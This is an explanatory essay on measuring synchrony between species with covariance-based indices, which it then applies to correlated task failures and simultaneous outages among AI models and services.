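Ranta's team had called the covariance method "of limited practical value" for detecting interactions or weighing competition against the environment. That seems right for both purposes, although covariances still explain why a total is steady or variable. Ranta and colleagues answered the reply in a single page, *The structure and strength of environmental variation modulate covariance patterns*. The two-competitor model can illustrate the effect of structure but not of strength, because the strength of the shocks, σ², cancels out of VR, though it may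 not when fluctuations are large.

### Equivalent competitors

Loreau and de Mazancourt raised a different objection in 2008. Like Hubbell's neutral theory, their model treats individuals of all species as equivalent, so each one competes as strongly with other species as with its own. Hubbell held the total number of individuals constant, but Loreau and de Mazancourt let it vary with crowding and outside conditions. In their model, a species can therefore become more abundant without others declining, although it can gain a larger share of the community only if others lose some of theirs.

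According to Gonzalez and Loreau, species' abundances in this model tend to covary positively even though their shares of the total covary negatively. Suppose two equivalent species have a combined abundance that averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20. Each makes up half of the total on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the shares vary independently of the total. Each species then has a variance of 126 and their covariance is +74, so VR is 1.59. If the total stayed at 100, the covariance would be −25 and VR would be 0.

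Gonzalez and Loreau conclude that positive correlations alone cannot rule out compensatory dynamics. Independence is the wrong baseline for competing species, because even completely equivalent competitors would not have a variance ratio (VR) of 1. They favour comparing a real community with a neutral model fitted to it. As of 2009, they knew of no study that had used this comparison to estimate how much compensation the environment causes.

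Such a baseline has to be calculated separately for each community, because neutral covariances can be positive or negative. A neutral community has no process that returns a species to its former share, so shares drift further apart over a longer record. In the example, the covariance becomes negative once the standard deviation of the shares exceeds about 10 percentage points. A short record could therefore show synchrony and a long one compensation, with no change in how the species compete.

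Species in the neutral model compete fully but still rise and fall together, so positive covariance is not a sign of weak competition. They fluctuate together because changing conditions affect the whole community. Houlahan's team proposed the same cause in their 2007 survey, so the model also supports that part of their argument.

### Competition and the variance of the total

Competition may not make the community total less variable, even where it makes species compensate. Ives, Gross and Klug (1999), in *Stability and variability in competitive communities*, combined several theoretical analyses and found that competition does not affect community-level variability. Competition makes the covariances between species more negative, but it also makes each species more variable, and the two effects cancel.

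Loreau and de Mazancourt derived a similar result in 2013 from a standard competition model. In their model, an individual of another species slows a population's growth β times as much as an individual of its own. All species have the same growth rate when rare, r, and differ only in how they respond to the environment. For small fluctuations,

(CV of the total)² = (φₑσₑ² + σ_d²/N) / (r(2 − r)).

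Here σₑ² is the variance of each species' response to the environment, and φₑ is the synchrony of those responses, measured from 0 to 1 like φ. The term σ_d²/N represents chance births and deaths, which matter less when the average total, N, is large. Competition enters the formula only through N.

The two-competitor model is a special case, with a = 1 − r/(1 + β) and c = rβ/(1 + β). The sum keeps a fraction a − c = 1 − r of its deviation, whatever the value of β. The values used above, a = 0.5 and c = 0.3, correspond to r = 0.8 and β = 0.6. Removing competition (β = 0) gives a = 0.2 and c = 0. The variances below are in units of σ² and assume uncorrelated shocks, with deviations measured relative to each species' mean.

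| | Without competition (β = 0) | With competition (β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the species' variances | 2.08 | 3.82 |
| Twice the covariance | 0 | −1.74 |
| Variance of the total | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| VR | 1.00 | 0.55 |

They cancel because competition also lowers the species' average abundances. Each species settles where the total crowding from both species equals the crowding it would experience living alone at its natural limit. A 10% increase in both species therefore slows their growth as much as a 10% increase slows the growth of a species living alone.

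Competition lowers the variance ratio (VR) here without making the total any steadier. The total has 55% of the variance it would have if the species kept their present variances but did not covary. Without competition, though, the species' variances would be smaller, and the total would vary just as much as it does now.

When chance births and deaths are included, competition makes the total slightly less steady because it reduces N. In the example, the average total falls from twice what one species could reach alone to 1.25 times that level. Loreau and de Mazancourt therefore call competition generally destabilising. This result is for species with equal parameters, and they found that differences in growth rate can stabilise the total.

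Only the similarity of species' responses to the environment remains in the formula. A UW–Madison news release on the 1999 paper reported that Ives and colleagues wanted ecologists to study these responses instead of concentrating on species interactions.

### What growth rates add

Loreau and de Mazancourt also suggested measuring the covariance of per-capita growth rates, which Gonzalez and Loreau describe as more predictable than that of abundances. In the two-competitor model, when fluctuations are small, a species' growth rate is proportional to the change in its deviation from one year to the next. The variance of these yearly changes is proportional to (1 + ρ)/(1 + a − c) for the sum of the two species' deviations and (1 − ρ)/(1 + a + c) for their difference. Putting these variances into the formula for VR gives the last column below.

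| c | ρ | VR of abundances | VR of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.54 | 1.86 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.55 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0 | −0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The two communities with the same VR for abundances differ in how their growth rates covary. Crowding slows the growth of both competitors at once, so their growth rates tend to fall together even though their abundances move in opposite directions. When species don't interact but respond in opposite ways to the environment, both their abundances and their growth rates covary negatively. Using growth rates as well as abundances can therefore distinguish competition from opposite environmental responses, at least for two equal species with accurate counts and no long-term trends.

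Growth rates also show more accurately how similarly the species respond to the weather. Without competition, VR would be 1.80 when ρ is 0.8 and 1.00 when ρ is 0. In both competitive communities, VR calculated from growth rates is close to these values, while VR calculated from abundances is lower.

### Estimating the causes directly

Mutshinda, O'Hara and Woiwod (2009), in *What drives community dynamics?*, took the approach that Ranta's team had recommended. O'Hara had worked on that team's simulations, and Woiwod had co-signed Houlahan's reply to them. The three fitted a statistical model to records of several kinds of organism, including moths, to divide each species' fluctuations into contributions from the environment, crowding by its own species and interactions with other species.

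Environmental fluctuations accounted for most of the changes. Crowding within a species mattered to varying degrees, and interactions between species had only minor effects. The environment also tended to synchronise the populations. These results agree with the 2007 survey's conclusion, but they rest on estimated interactions instead of the sign of a covariance. *Environmental variability and population dynamics*, a study of ducks, cites a similar finding by Almaraz and colleagues, who found that interactions between species explained a negligible share of the variance among waterfowl in marshes in southwest Spain. The duck study left such interactions out of its own model, so it does not test them further.

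Tredennick and colleagues point out weaknesses in this approach. Plants and animals compete as individuals, so yearly totals may not reveal it reliably. Mutshinda and colleagues also did not calculate how much synchrony would change if competition or environmental variation disappeared.

Tredennick and colleagues used maps of individual plants from five semiarid grasslands in the western United States. Botanists had mapped every plant in permanent one-square-metre plots every year for 19 to 41 years, starting as early as 1915. The researchers used these maps to estimate how a plant's survival and growth depended on its size, the year, and crowding by plants of its own and other species. They estimated the number of new plants from each species' cover in the plot. They then used these estimates to simulate the two to four dominant species at each site.

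The researchers could switch off any of three causes in the simulations. They removed competition between species by setting the effects of other species to zero, while keeping crowding within each species. They removed environmental variation by giving every year the same growing conditions. They removed chance from births and deaths by switching to a model without random differences between individuals. They measured synchrony with the growth-rate version of φ.

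Average φ was 0.62 with environmental variation and 0.43 without it. Removing interactions between species changed it by at most 5% at any site.

| Site | Species | Lowest φ if independent | Observed φ, growth rates | Observed φ, cover | Change in simulated φ without environmental variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | 2 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.92 | −40% |
| Arizona | 2 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.80 | −33% |
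| Kansas | 3 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.15 | −48% |
| Montana | 4 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.54 | −39% |
| Idaho | 4 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.18 | +9% |

The average φ of 0.43 is close to what independent species would produce. With so few species at each site, φ for independent species would average at least 0.37, and more if their variances differed. Most of the synchrony beyond that level therefore disappeared when every year was alike.

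Idaho is an exception because the sagebrush *Artemisia tripartita* could not recover from low numbers in a constant environment, so its population dwindled during the simulations. When the researchers left this species out, removing environmental variation reduced synchrony in Idaho too.

In Kansas, φ for cover is too low for independent species, so the covariances in cover must have been negative on balance. However, φ for growth rates is well above the minimum for independence. Strong competitors produce this combination in the two-species model, but Tredennick and colleagues found weak interactions at all five sites, so slow shifts in cover are a more likely cause. A trend can strongly affect the covariance of cover while hardly affecting that of yearly growth rates, so comparing the two measures cannot replace estimating competition.

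Removing competition had little effect because competition between these grasses and shrubs was weak: they overlap little in what they need. Tredennick and colleagues say their results do not contradict the idea that stronger competition can cause compensation. They studied only a few dominant plants, and expect interactions to matter more where predators and prey are both present. Their estimate of the environment's effect covers anything that makes one year different from another, such as weather, disease or grasshopper outbreaks.

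Plot size also affected synchrony. A simulated plot of one square metre held 17 plants on average, and chance births and deaths made the species noticeably less synchronous. A plot of 25 square metres held 357, and its synchrony depended almost entirely on the environment. This supports the idea that small grassland plots are less synchronous partly because of their size.

### Experiments that point the other way

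Gross and colleagues reanalysed 27 experiments that compare the same species growing together and alone. In both grasslands and algae, species were less correlated when grown together, as measured by the Gross index (η). Since conditions were otherwise the same, interactions must have made the species less synchronous. Zhao and colleagues also attributed part of the compensation in American grasslands to interactions.

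Some of this effect could come from one-off replacement. The researchers had sown or mixed these communities, and the grassland mixtures kept changing during the experiments. Thirteen of the 27 experiments had only three sampling dates, too few to tell one-off replacement from repeated compensation.

Gross and colleagues interpret the lower correlations as a sign that interactions help to steady the total. Their other results fit the theory of Ives and colleagues at least as well. In grasslands, individual species varied more in richer mixtures. The total was steadier relative to its mean mainly because richer mixtures produced more biomass, which raised the mean more than the standard deviation. However, the theory would suggest that species' responses to the environment when grown alone predict how much diversity steadies the total, and Gross and colleagues found no sign of this.

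The Portal rodents provide a test in a natural community, because excluding kangaroo rats gave independent evidence that the rodents compete. Ernest and colleagues still found significant positive covariance in the number of animals (p = 0.032). Portal is a real example of the pattern Ranta's team had simulated, in which competing species appear synchronous when measured by their counts.

The negative covariance in energy use was also significant (p = 0.039), and Ernest and colleagues cite it as evidence that competition drives compensation at Portal. They also argue that changes in the food supply cannot alone explain the positive covariance in numbers, because such changes should affect both measures. But both p-values are close to 0.05 and the community changed slowly over decades, so the covariances might not be significant in a test that allowed for persistence.

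The change in vegetation could also explain the negative covariance. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, shrubs replaced much of the grass at the site. Rodents that prefer shrubland increased their share of the community's energy use, while grassland species' share fell. Competition for seeds would link the gains to the losses, but opposite responses to the vegetation could produce negative covariance without competition. The evidence that these rodents compete comes mainly from the exclusion experiment.

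Over periods of months to a few years, even strongly competing rodents at Portal usually increased and decreased together, because rain brought more food for all of them. Compensation appeared only over a longer period, as the habitat changed. Barraquand and colleagues expect compensation particularly where the environment changes while space or food is firmly limited, and the slow changes at Portal fit that description.

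### What remains of the 2007 inference

Positive covariance shows that something synchronises species more strongly than competition and their different responses to the environment separate them. In most communities this is probably a shared environment, as Houlahan's team proposed, which can include food and predators as well as weather. Mutshinda's and Tredennick's teams reached the same conclusion by estimating the effects of the environment directly. Overshooting populations and shared counting errors could explain some of the positive results, but probably not most of them, because the organisms are so different.

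The same covariance can occur with strong competition or with none, so the survey does not show that competition is weak. The direct estimates do suggest that interactions have little effect on yearly fluctuations in several communities, but the species in the most detailed study overlap little in what they need. It is unclear how often interactions have so little effect in other communities, and the experiments analysed by Gross and colleagues suggest that this is not true everywhere.

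Even a correct conclusion about yearly fluctuations would not establish how much competition limits average abundance. In the two-competitor model with a VR of 1.54, each species' average abundance is 37.5% lower than it would be without the other. An ecologist could detect this effect by removing one of the species, but not by surveying covariances.

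## Measuring whether AI systems fail on the same tasks

People often use several AI systems together, for example by having one check another's work or by taking a majority vote. This helps only if the systems tend to fail on different tasks. The measures developed for species can test whether they do, with systems in place of species and tasks in place of years. Each entry in the table is 1 if the system failed the task and 0 if it succeeded.

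If a system fails a share p of the tasks, the variance of its results is p(1 − p). The total for a task is the number of systems that failed it, so

VR = (variance of the number of systems failing per task) / (sum of p(1 − p) over all systems).

A variance ratio (VR) above 1 means the systems tend to fail on the same tasks. The Loreau–de Mazancourt index (φ) and the Gross index (η) also apply, with √(p(1 − p)) as each system's standard deviation.

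The analogy is weak in two respects. Tasks have no natural order, so trends, timescales and persistence have no counterpart. This makes chance easier to judge, because shuffling each system's results separately is a fair model of independence if the tasks are unrelated. (Near-duplicate questions are a problem, as neighbouring plots are for botanists.)

Systems also do not compete with one another. A rodent that eats a seed leaves less for the others, but a system that fails a task does not make the others more likely to succeed, so there is no reason to expect negative covariance. The idea that species respond differently to the same conditions carries over better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, borrow the ecological term "response diversity" for this and argue that it is what allows redundancy to protect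 against failure.

### Five systems and two kinds of task

Suppose five systems take a test in which a tenth of the tasks are hard. Each system fails 55% of the hard tasks and 5% of the easy ones, so it fails 10% overall (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.10). Within each group of tasks, the systems fail independently of one another.

Any two systems both fail 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25% of the tasks, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. The covariance is 0.0325 − 0.01 = 0.0225, and each system's variance is 0.09, so the correlation is 0.25. With five systems, VR is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2.0, φ is 0.40, twice its value for independent systems, and η is 0.38. All five systems fail together on 0.50% of tasks, compared with 0.001% for independent systems.

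Tasks that are hard for all the systems make their failures coincide, much as shared weather makes the populations of different species rise and fall together. The systems do not influence each other, and their failures can coincide even if they share no code or training data.

Compensation can only be weak when failures are rare. If no two of these systems ever failed the same task, half of the tasks would have exactly one failing system and the other half would have none. The variance of the number failing would be 0.25 and the systems' variances would still sum to 0.45, so VR would be 0.56. The correlation between each pair of systems would be only −0.11, and η would be −0.27. If each system failed 1% of tasks, VR could not fall below 0.96. A VR just under 1 can therefore mean that the systems' failures overlap as little as possible.

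The top of the scale also changes, because with yes-or-no data φ can reach 1 only if all systems have the same error rate. If one system fails 10% of tasks and another fails 5%, they can fail together on at most 5% of tasks, so their correlation cannot exceed 0.69 and φ cannot exceed 0.85.

None of the three indices shows how often all the systems fail on the same task. VR, φ and η depend only on error rates and pairwise correlations, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, for three or more systems, these do not determine how often all of them fail together. In each row of the table below, five systems each fail 10% of tasks.

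| How the failures arise | VR | All five fail | At least three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.0 | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| From hard and easy tasks, as above | 2.0 | 0.50% | 6.0% |
| 2.7% of tasks defeat every system; on the rest, each fails 7.5% independently | 2.0 | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Exactly three random systems fail on 10.8% of tasks, and exactly one on 17.5% | 2.0 | 0% | 10.8% |

The last three groups have the same VR, φ and η. Of these, the group with tasks that every system fails is the worst for a user who needs at least one correct answer, but the best for a user who takes a majority vote.

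### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the machine uses the output that most versions agree on. Engineers had assumed separately written programs would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why failures are usually not independent. Let θ(x) be the share of programs that would fail on input x, out of all those programmers might write. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this probability exceeds the square of the average failure rate by the variance of θ. Failures are therefore independent only if practically all inputs are equally difficult. In the example of the five systems, θ is 0.55 for hard tasks and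 0.05 for easy ones, and its variance equals the covariance, 0.0225.

A variance cannot be negative, so in this model randomly chosen programs never compensate on average. An engineer who wanted a VR reliably below 1 would have to select programs that tend to fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, most versions succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent. The expected number assumed that each program had the same failure rate on every input, so shared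 difficulty counted as dependence. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem might be harder than others.

VR for their data is only 1.47. About 80% of the failures involved only one program at a time, and one unreliable program caused half of the total. These solitary failures add equally to the numerator and denominator of VR, which pulls it towards 1. When failures are rare, VR can be modest despite a large excess of joint failures.

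Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected. This ratio is lower than the students' tenfold one, but the count treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which 18 fail. The published figures are consistent with 18 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs, which would give a VR of about 8.

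Many of these programs made the same geometrical mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages often didn't prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs in different languages in which both programs failed on at least one input, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still helped. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and groups of three on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average for groups of three would have been about 0.3.

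### Correlated errors in language models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes:

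effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / 4.13 = 2.18.

If all models have the same error rate, the denominator is VR and the number of effective votes is 1/φ. The nine models had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%, so VR is about 4.1 and φ about 0.46, compared with 0.11 for independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. Stronger models have since replaced those on this panel, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

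Other measures start from agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on error consistency, an index from research on image recognition:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two systems agree on a task when both are right or both are wrong. In the five-system example, two systems agree on 86.5% of tasks and would agree on 82% if they failed independently, so error consistency is 0.045/0.18, or 0.25. This equals their correlation, as it always does when the two error rates are equal. When the rates differ, error consistency is closer to zero than the correlation is.

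Two systems can both be wrong and still give different answers. Goel and colleagues therefore propose CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which uses the probability that each model assigns to every option in a multiple-choice question. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option. Expected agreement is what that probability would be if each model had the same chance of being right on every question and were equally likely to choose any wrong option. If the five systems answered four-option questions with complete confidence, CAPA would be 0.28 for two systems that always chose the same wrong option when both failed, and 0.16 if they chose wrong options at random. VR would be 2.0 in both cases, because it does not depend on which wrong option a system chooses.

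In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

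This measure ignores how often two models fail together, so it is not a version of VR, φ or η. Its null model also assumes that all wrong answers to a question are equally likely. If one wrong option looks especially plausible, even unrelated models will agree on it. Tieman and Markou correct for this by using other models' answers to estimate how often each wrong option is chosen. However, they calculate the expected rate of joint failure from each model's average error rate, so tasks that are hard for all models still raise their score.

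Tieman and Markou used this measure to test whether differences in how models write predict differences in how they fail. They compared 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts by compressing the responses in pairs, since texts with common patterns compress better together. Models whose responses had less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the association was modest (average partial correlation of −0.22). When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

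Lower correlation does not guarantee fewer joint failures, because error rates matter too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the identity

rate of joint failure = p₁p₂ + correlation × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues tested how often pairs of models both accepted a false claim, using simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to judge acceptance. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the rates of joint failure were nearly the same, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With another type, pairs from different families had a lower correlation but a slightly higher rate of joint failure. They also divide the correlation by the highest value possible given the two error rates, much as φ is the variance of a total divided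 by its maximum.

### When every system fails

Chen measured how often every model in a group fails on the same question. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%), so no method that picks one of their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. With only 17 such questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3.0% and 8.1%. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations between models predicted a rate of only 2.3%.

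A multiple-choice test can hide questions that no model can answer. When Chen gave 79 science questions to a group of models as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. Without the answer options, all the models failed the same ten questions. Guessing explains much of the difference. If 52 models knew nothing and guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would get a given question wrong is 0.75⁵², or about one in three million.

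An incorrect answer key has the opposite effect, like an observer who miscounts every species in the same year. Suppose five systems each fail 10% of tasks independently, but the key is wrong for 2% of tasks, so all five appear to fail those tasks. VR rises from 1 to 1.6, and the share of tasks that all five appear to fail rises from 0.001% to 2%.

Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve. For two systems with independent errors, they account for about a fifth of the questions both appear to fail if each system really fails 30% of questions, and about nine tenths if each really fails 5%. Accurate models would also tend to agree on these questions, because they would give the correct answer and be marked wrong. This could explain part of the higher agreement that Kim and colleagues found among accurate models, though their results don't show how large that part is.

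Checking the answer key can rule out mistakes in it as the main cause of shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, flagged 5.5% of its questions because their listed answers might be wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' shared error per question by only 5.3%, so a faulty key was not the main cause.

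Models' answering habits on multiple-choice tests can also look like shared ignorance. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. The pattern also depended on a single small model, much as one dominant species can determine a community's VR.

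An applicant rejected by every system may have been rejected correctly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. But if every firm ranked applicants perfectly, they would all choose the same quarter, and 75% would get no interview. Independence is a poor baseline here because it assumes that firms have no judgement. To show that the models wrongly exclude people, we would need to know which rejected applicants were suitable.

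### Is shared difficulty part of the problem?

Most of these measures compare systems with a null model in which every task is equally hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data with a model in which tasks differ in difficulty:

probability of a correct answer = Φ(discrimination × ability + easiness).

Each system has an ability, and each question has a discrimination and an easiness. Φ (not the index φ) is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Jo and colleagues subtracted these probabilities from the actual results and correlated the differences. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

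The same would happen to the five invented systems. Their VR is 2.0 across all tasks, but exactly 1 among the hard tasks alone and among the easy tasks alone. The mix of tasks therefore affects VR even if the systems stay the same. If a test designer discarded every task that all five systems passed, VR would fall from 2.0 to 0.96, close to the value of 1 expected if the systems failed independently.

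However, Jo and colleagues had to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, those models looked almost uncorrelated, because any question they all missed counted as hard. Adding other companies' models showed that some of these questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's models, and the measured correlation among OpenAI's models rose. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can account for any pattern of joint failure.

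Copies of a single model are the extreme case, since they share all its weaknesses. Yet in the study of numerical estimates, errors in answers drawn independently from one model were almost uncorrelated (correlations between −0.01 and +0.03) once the model's average error on each question was removed, so by this measure the copies are independent. Different models' average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65, using measures that limit the influence of extreme values.

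A measure of difficulty that does not come from the models avoids this circularity. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each model's errors within the groups. This preserved difficulty for people but removed any other connection between the models. The average correlation fell from 0.391 (a VR of about 4.1) to 0.060 (about 1.5). Difficulty for people, as measured by their disagreement, therefore explains only a small part of the joint failures. Toups and colleagues likewise found in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) that ambiguity and errors among people only partly explained which cases every system got wrong.

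A comparison with people can still mislead if the task is partly unpredictable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. If the models' errors had equal variances, VR would be about 2.5 out of a possible 3. But an unexpected event makes every well-informed forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some of this correlation would remain between unrelated models.

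The null model should therefore depend on the question. Someone who relies on a panel of AI models needs to know how often they fail together for any reason, so the null model should not control for task difficulty. A researcher testing whether shared training causes the joint failures has to control for difficulty.

| Measure | Null model | Relation to VR, φ and η |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs with joint failures (Knight and Leveson; Ron and colleagues) | Each program has one failure rate for all inputs | Detects positive covariance, as VR does, but ignores how many programs fail |
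| Effective votes (Kohli) | Equally hard tasks; a separate test allows for difficulty for people | 1/φ if error rates are equal |
| Error consistency (Goel and colleagues) | Equally hard tasks | Gives VR if error rates are equal |
| CAPA (Goel and colleagues) | Equally hard tasks and equally tempting wrong answers | No equivalent; also compares the answers given |
| Agreement when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | Equally tempting wrong answers | No equivalent; ignores the rate of joint failure |
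| Corrected agreement on wrong answers (Tieman and Markou) | Equally hard tasks, but some wrong answers are more tempting | No equivalent; combines joint failure with choice of answer |
| Scaled correlation (Gorbett and colleagues) | Equally hard tasks | Divides by a maximum, like φ, but is zero for independent systems, like η |
| Correlation after removing difficulty (Jo and colleagues) | Tasks differ in difficulty | Similar to VR after removing the effect of shared weather |
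| Rate at which all systems fail (Chen) | None needed | VR, φ and η do not determine it |

An experiment can identify a cause more directly than a better null model can. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, varied what systems had in common and measured how often the same people received bad outcomes from all of them. Sharing training data reliably made these shared bad outcomes more common. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks), because the method of adaptation also mattered. Comparing systems with and without shared training data on the same tasks keeps difficulty constant, much as the plots at Portal that were fenced to keep out kangaroo rats had the same weather as the plots that weren't.

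## Measuring whether AI systems fail at the same time

Outages, weekly error rates and incident counts are true time series. The table still has a column for each AI system, but its rows are days or weeks instead of tasks. For outages, an entry is 1 if the system had an outage that day and 0 otherwise. The order of the rows matters again, so the ecological methods for trends, timescales and persistence apply almost unchanged.

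### Outages on the same day

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) collected the outages that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had reported on their status pages up to August 2024. For each pair of services, it counted the days on which both had an outage. The last two columns below follow from its data, assuming that each service's outage rate was the same in the period covered by both records as over its whole record.

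| Pair of services | Days with outages at both | Expected if independent | VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Anthropic's API | 24 | 1.7 | 1.88 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 7 | 3.2 | 1.11 |
| ChatGPT and Character.AI | 1 | 3.2 | 0.92 |
| Claude and Character.AI | 0 | 2.0 | 0.91 |

Claude and Anthropic's API, which gives developers access to the same models, have a variance ratio (VR) close to 2, the highest possible value. They evidently share components, since 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services. At OpenAI, only 8% of incidents affected all four services.

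Chu and colleagues found no correlation between services from different providers and suggested that users can use one as a backup for another. Their conclusion is a little too strong for ChatGPT and Claude. ChatGPT had outages on 24% of the days when Claude did, but on only 11% of all days. If the outages were independent, the probability of at least seven shared outage days would be about 0.03. However, this rises to 0.13 if all of ChatGPT's recorded outages fell in the period the two records share, so the evidence for a link is also weak.

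Working hours could explain part of the overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic both had more incidents on weekdays, when more people use their services for work. If all outages fell on weekdays, ChatGPT and Claude would share about 4.5 outage days by chance instead of 3.2.

Two outages on the same day may be hours apart. The median incident took 1.3 hours to resolve at ChatGPT and 0.9 hours at Claude. If two such incidents began at random times on the same day, they would overlap only about 9% of the time. Someone who always needs at least one of the services should therefore measure joint failure in minutes rather than days.

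### Overlapping outages in 2026

Outages have become much more common since then. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports data from Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints. On a high-disruption day, a service receives more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Four AI services had 6 such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, so a VR for the four would mostly reflect Claude's outages. Part of the increase may be due to the services having more users to complain.

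With so many incidents, some will overlap by chance. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) lists about 89 hours of incidents at Anthropic and 45 at OpenAI. If these were independent, and no company's own incidents overlapped, we would expect both companies to have open incidents at the same time for about 5 hours that month. For February, the expected overlap is about 34 hours, based on the 282 and 80 hours listed in IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026). Most of these incidents were minor, so an overlap doesn't necessarily mean that both services were unusable.

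On 3 September 2026, several major AI services failed within two hours of each other. The times below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*.

| Service | Start (UTC) | What the company said |
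|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 | A routing error |
| Gemini | Complaints from about 14:45 | Google acknowledged no incident |

SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to its "compute partners". It did not name them, but Anthropic rents a data centre called Colossus 1 from SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). A shared supplier is therefore a plausible explanation for the failures of Grok and Claude, which began within minutes of each other. It is a less plausible explanation for ChatGPT's failure, which began more than an hour later and which OpenAI explained differently. No company has confirmed a common cause.

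### Three causes of the same covariance

AI systems can fail together because they share a supplier or component, because the same outside event strains them all, or because a failure spreads from one to another. The covariance can be the same in all three cases. Suppose two services each fail in 10% of weeks and both fail in 4% of weeks, compared with 1% if they were independent. Their variance ratio (VR) is then 1.33, whichever cause is responsible.

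| Cause | How the failures arise |
|---|---|
| Shared supplier | The supplier fails in 3.6% of weeks and takes down both services; each also fails on its own in 6.7% |
| Outside event | Demand surges in 10% of weeks, when each service has a 62% chance of failing; in other weeks the chance is 4.2% |
| Spread | Each service fails on its own in 8.3% of weeks, and a failure has a 22% chance of bringing down the other |

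If weeks were independent, the two services' records would have the same statistical properties in all three cases, so no index calculated from the records could identify the cause, however long they were.

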